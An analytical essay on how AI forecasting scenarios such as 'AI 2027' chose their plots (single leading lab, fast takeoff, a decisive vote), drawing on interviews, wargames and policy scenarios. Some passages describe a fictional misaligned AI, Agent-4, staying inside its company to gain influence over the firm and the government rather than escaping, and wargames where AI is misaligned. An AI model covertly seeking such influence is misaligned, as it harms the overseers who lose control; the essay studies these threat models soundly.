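When the team started work in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and Lifland says the default was to predict that the future would resemble the present. As publication approached, the race looked closer. By then, changing the number of companies would have affected every later part of the story, so the team kept its single leader. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely, and that the team might have foreseen it. OpenAI led at first mostly because it was the first to use far more computing power, and that advantage was unlikely to last once its rivals could buy chips too.

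The story's single laboratory began as a forecast and stayed because removing it was too much work. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, had suggested a simpler explanation, that readers can follow one company more easily than two, but Lifland didn't give that as a reason.

Several parts of the plot of *AI 2027* depend on a single company being in the lead. OpenBrain keeps its best systems to itself for months, which Lifland thinks would be less likely in a close race. Agent-4 also has good reason to stay inside the company, where it can gain influence first over OpenBrain and then over the government that relies on OpenBrain. If it escaped, it would have few chips and many people hunting for it. Filan pointed out that with three equally advanced companies, each company's AI might influence only a third of the government. Writers who added two rivals would therefore have to work out a new strategy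 for the AI as well as new characters.

Lifland still sees ways in which one company could pull ahead late in a takeoff. The government might rely on one company even if its rivals were almost as good. The leader might also be able to buy its rivals' chips. If a chip earned its owner 100 a month running a weaker AI and would earn the leader 300, both would gain in the short run from renting it at any price in between. The team has offered these forecasts as possibilities, not as the reason OpenBrain was alone in the lead to begin with.

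### Why takeoff lasts a year

Lifland says it would also have been a large job to move the takeoff to 2028 or 2029, or to make it twice as fast or twice as slow. The team did make some forecasts before writing the text. It estimated computing power early and put the figures straight into the story, where it could easily adjust them later. It also listed the goals an AI might have before choosing one for Agent-4. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later. They helped the team space the milestones within the year, but they mainly explained reasoning the writers already had.

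Alexander gives these supplements a larger role, writing in Astral Codex Ten that they turn the scenario from a "cool story" into a research-backed contribution to the debate. The two accounts are compatible, since a forecast can support a plot that it didn't produce. But the agreement between the takeoff forecast and the story doesn't independently confirm either, because the same people made both and had largely settled the story first.

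There is good evidence that the writers believed in a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027 when drafting began, and the title of AI 2027 reflects it. Lifland was more sceptical, with a median in the mid-2030s about a year before publication. It moved to around 2031 after work on the timelines model and the release of METR's data on time horizons. If he had only been inventing support for a finished plot, he would have had no need to change his own estimate, or to leave it about four years later than the title's date.

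The scenario's takeoff is nevertheless faster than Lifland's later estimates. By the time of the AXRP interview, which took place before *AI 2040* appeared but came out in August 2026, his median time from automated coding to superintelligence was two years, with a 20% chance of about ten years or more. He considers slower takeoffs plausible, but calls them "less pressing", because people could address them later, and in some cases harder to analyse.

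That reason concerns what the stories are for, since a warning is most useful when there is least time to react. It is a sensible way to choose what to work on, but it skews the set of published stories. If a writer puts half their probability on takeoffs longer than two years but describes only shorter ones, every story will be faster than the writer's median. Readers who treat the stories as a sample of what the writer expects will then expect too fast a takeoff.

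### Where the two endings came from

The first complete version of *AI 2027* had one ending, the race to extinction, which seemed most plausible to the team. The writers then asked what would be most likely to leave people in control from the same starting point, and added a more hopeful branch that went through several versions. The committee vote may already have been in the earlier text, but it became the point where the story splits only when the team added the second ending.

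Two stories that share an opening must branch at some point, but that point doesn't have to be a decision, and it doesn't have to determine how the stories end. An accident or a failed experiment could separate the two endings just as well. Using a vote shows readers that people could have acted otherwise, which suits a team that wants to show what a better outcome would take.

Lifland's reasons for the two endings are mostly of this kind. The writers wanted to see what success might look like and which decisions separated it from failure. They also worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were, and thought two would appeal to more readers. These are good reasons to write a second ending, but they are not evidence that one vote would decide the future.

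The team also tried for some time to write a safer ending, in which people would survive even if two or three months were not enough to solve alignment. They couldn't find a realistic way for governments to allow a longer slowdown, given the race with China. The failure may mean that a long slowdown is unlikely, as Lifland thinks. But years of cautious negotiation are also hard to turn into a convincing story, and the writers, who were judging by what felt realistic, could not easily tell these two explanations apart.

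*AI 2040* assumes that the American government makes good choices. Filan suggested, and Lifland agreed, that the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* tries to forecast what governments would do and is hopeful about alignment, while *AI 2040* is hopeful about governments and tries to forecast alignment. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2040* to recommend the decisive choice that the president makes in it.

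According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project's recommended scenario puts its intelligence explosion in 2040 only "for narrative flow", and if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure of their work, people should give them that time. The team also moved its ideas about dividing up the galaxies out of the main text because it feared they would put off policymakers in Washington. In a comment thread, one of the project's writers said the shorter scenarios about rival plans, including a complete shutdown, got less detail and ended without a definite outcome. The recommended plan therefore has the clearest turning point partly because the team did the most work on it.

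The strongest sign that anyone on the team also forecasts a decisive choice is elsewhere in Lifland's interview. When Filan asked whether the future would contain one dominant AI or many, Lifland replied that in a fast takeoff there might be a lock-in moment, when a company, a government or a small group of them could determine what happens next. Many AIs might exist later, but "it all flowed through this one choice about how to direct the future". Lifland called this a simplified picture and had no strong view about the number of AIs. This answer supports the expectation that a few people will be able to decide a great deal, but not that they will do so by voting or on a single day.

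### Over thirty games

The team also tested its ideas in role-playing exercises. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, it has run more than 30, and about 25 of them informed the scenario. Each takes four hours and has 8–14 players. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

Every game starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen its weights. The AI Futures Project starts there because it considers this the last point in the story that comes close to a robust prediction. After that, it expects major governments to consider extreme moves.

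Most games end with superintelligence, but they get there by different routes. Sometimes the governments react too late and lose power to the leading company. The AI follows people's intentions in some games and is misaligned in others. Cyberattacks always happen, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have escalated to a third world war.

These results can't show that takeoff will be fast or that one company will lead it, because the players begin with a superhuman coder in one company's hands. All the games also share the same assumptions about how AI works, so if those are wrong, playing 30 times won't correct them. The variety of endings is more informative. If similar starting positions lead to a world war in one game and to a company taking power in another, what people do afterward seems to matter a great deal. That fits a critical juncture of several months better than a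 single decisive vote.

The form of the exercise also tends to produce quick decisions by identifiable people, even if the real process would be slow and involve many people. A dozen players each have a role and a few hours to play it. If a game covers a year of events, each month gets 20 minutes. A player acting as president can order a shutdown in one sentence, while a real president would face lawyers, Congress and officials who disagree.

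### A story chosen because it was easy

On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose the setup of the Sable story because it is "plausible and easy to write". They set it in the near future for the same reason. A story set later would need more invented history, and each invented detail could be wrong. They are uncertain whether such a situation will arise soon.

Yudkowsky and Soares also list other ways the story could have begun. In one, researchers find a way for AI to keep learning throughout its life, or to learn from much less data. In another, progress stalls, people say the bubble has burst, and a new algorithm appears some time in the next decade. The third, the story of the ordinary Tuesday, has no breakthrough. They treat the breakthrough as replaceable and forecast that nearly all routes lead to the same outcome.

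They write that ten stories, or a hundred, would have made that point better, but that they had neither the time nor the space. They consider a gradual opening possible, but the only story they wrote in full opens with a sudden breakthrough. If other writers also choose whichever version is easiest, the public will see sudden breakthroughs in stories far more often than those writers' forecasts would suggest.

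### Forks made for policymakers

The Centre for Future Generations tried to choose its plots by a set procedure. Between August 2024 and April 2025, its researchers listed 25 factors that could affect important decisions about AI, then cut them to nine that were fairly independent of one another. Each either happens or doesn't, which makes 512 combinations. One factor is whether any developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors, so the combinations include futures with a single leading laboratory and futures without one.

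The researchers then removed combinations they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, they judged that the United States and China would not start an all-out AI race unless AI could automate AI research. That rule removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. They also ruled out combinations in which a developer had a year's lead, China was less than a year behind the United States and no international agreement existed. Together the two rules leave 336 combinations. After making similar judgements, the researchers grouped the remaining combinations into ten narratives.

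The researchers left out the case in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse matters more for policy and they wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. They also chose not to assign probabilities to the scenarios, so that readers would concentrate on the decisions that lead to each outcome.

Özcan and colleagues left a sudden jump, which they defined as going from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month, off their final list of nine factors because its main effect would be to make misalignment more likely. Each of their five published scenarios still splits into two endings. Where two storylines had the same early years, the researchers used one text until a distinctive event separated them. They call the point of separation a critical juncture.

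Some of these forks reflect a disagreement among experts or a change in the news rather than a decision. The researchers first assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but experts told them that a long standoff was also possible, so they kept both endings. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its models, they added an ending to the takeoff scenario in which developers are spread more widely around the world. But the overall purpose was to help policymakers. Özcan and colleagues start from the view that today's policy decisions will shape outcomes for decades, so their scenarios naturally show readers where the paths divide.

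The British Government Office for Science also combined uncertain factors, six for its 2026 set, but its scenarios don't have paired endings. So combining factors systematically doesn't produce forks by itself. The Centre for Future Generations got its forks by telling year-by-year stories to people who have to make choices along the way.

The Centre's work is not fully independent of *AI 2027* either. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the experts who commented on the Centre's drafts. The Centre also took some of its early ideas about what to track from Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, which covered the years to 2026, and used the computing forecasts behind *AI 2027* as an upper limit for its own.

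### Sorting the three parts

The table gives the most likely source of each part of the familiar plot, judging by what the writers have said.

| Part | Main source | Evidence | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| One breakthrough | Forecast in *AI 2027*, craft in the Sable story | Kokotajlo's 2027 median when drafting began, and the later takeoff estimates | Lifland's median takeoff is now twice as long as the scenario's |
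| One laboratory | Forecast at first, then craft | OpenAI seemed to lead in early 2024, and a later change meant too much rewriting | Lifland still thinks one company could pull ahead late in a takeoff |
| One decision | Mostly purpose | The *AI 2027* team added its hopeful branch second, and *AI 2040* recommends a choice | Lifland also expects a possible lock-in moment if takeoff is fast |

The *AI 2027* team expected a fast takeoff before they had a plot, so the table does not support the simplest storytelling explanation, that writers invent a fast takeoff to create a climax. It also does not support reading the whole plot as a forecast. The single decision owes the most to what the writers wanted to show, and the single laboratory is the part that the writers who used it have most clearly abandoned.

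### What would test these accounts

Lifland's account of his reasons may be wrong, because he was discussing choices made about two years earlier. He had to try to recall the main reasons for the two endings, and he didn't remember exactly how the companies stood in early 2024. He also knew by then that the race had become close, which could have made his reasons seem clearer in hindsight. His unflattering statements are the most believable, since a forecaster gains nothing by admitting that a feature stayed in because it was too much trouble to remove.

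People also can't report influences they never noticed. Someone who has seen many films about a machine in a laboratory may find that plot plausible without knowing why. A writer's reasons for choosing a plot don't determine whether it is accurate. The team kept OpenBrain's lead partly to avoid rewriting the story, but a company could still gain a long lead in 2027.

The simplest way to test whether a plot reflects its writer's forecast would be for writers to record their forecasts before drafting. Each would give the probability that one company will be at least six months ahead when AI automates coding, that takeoff will last less than a year, and that one identifiable decision will largely settle the outcome. A story that includes such a decision reflects the forecast if its writer gave that a 60% chance, but a writer who gave it 15% included the decision for reasons of craft or purpose.

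The AI Futures Project could also publish its discarded drafts and the text from before Alexander's last rewrite. If the committee already decides the ending in that text, his rewriting didn't make the vote decisive. The first complete version would show whether the vote was there before the hopeful branch.

A team could also leave some choices to chance by drawing the length of takeoff and the size of the leader's lead at random from its own forecasts, then writing whatever story resulted. With Lifland's median of two years, about half the stories would have takeoffs longer than that, and the chance that ten stories would all have shorter ones is 1 in 1,024. Some of the stories would be dull, which would be useful to know.

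Scenarios by independent writers could help too. The AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for any high-quality alternative scenario, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones followed, given how much attention *AI 2027* received. A more controlled test would give several groups the same forecasts and ask half to write for accuracy and half for a wide audience. If only the groups writing for a wide audience ended their stories on a single vote, the vote would look like a storytelling choice. If both did, it would be harder to dismiss as one.
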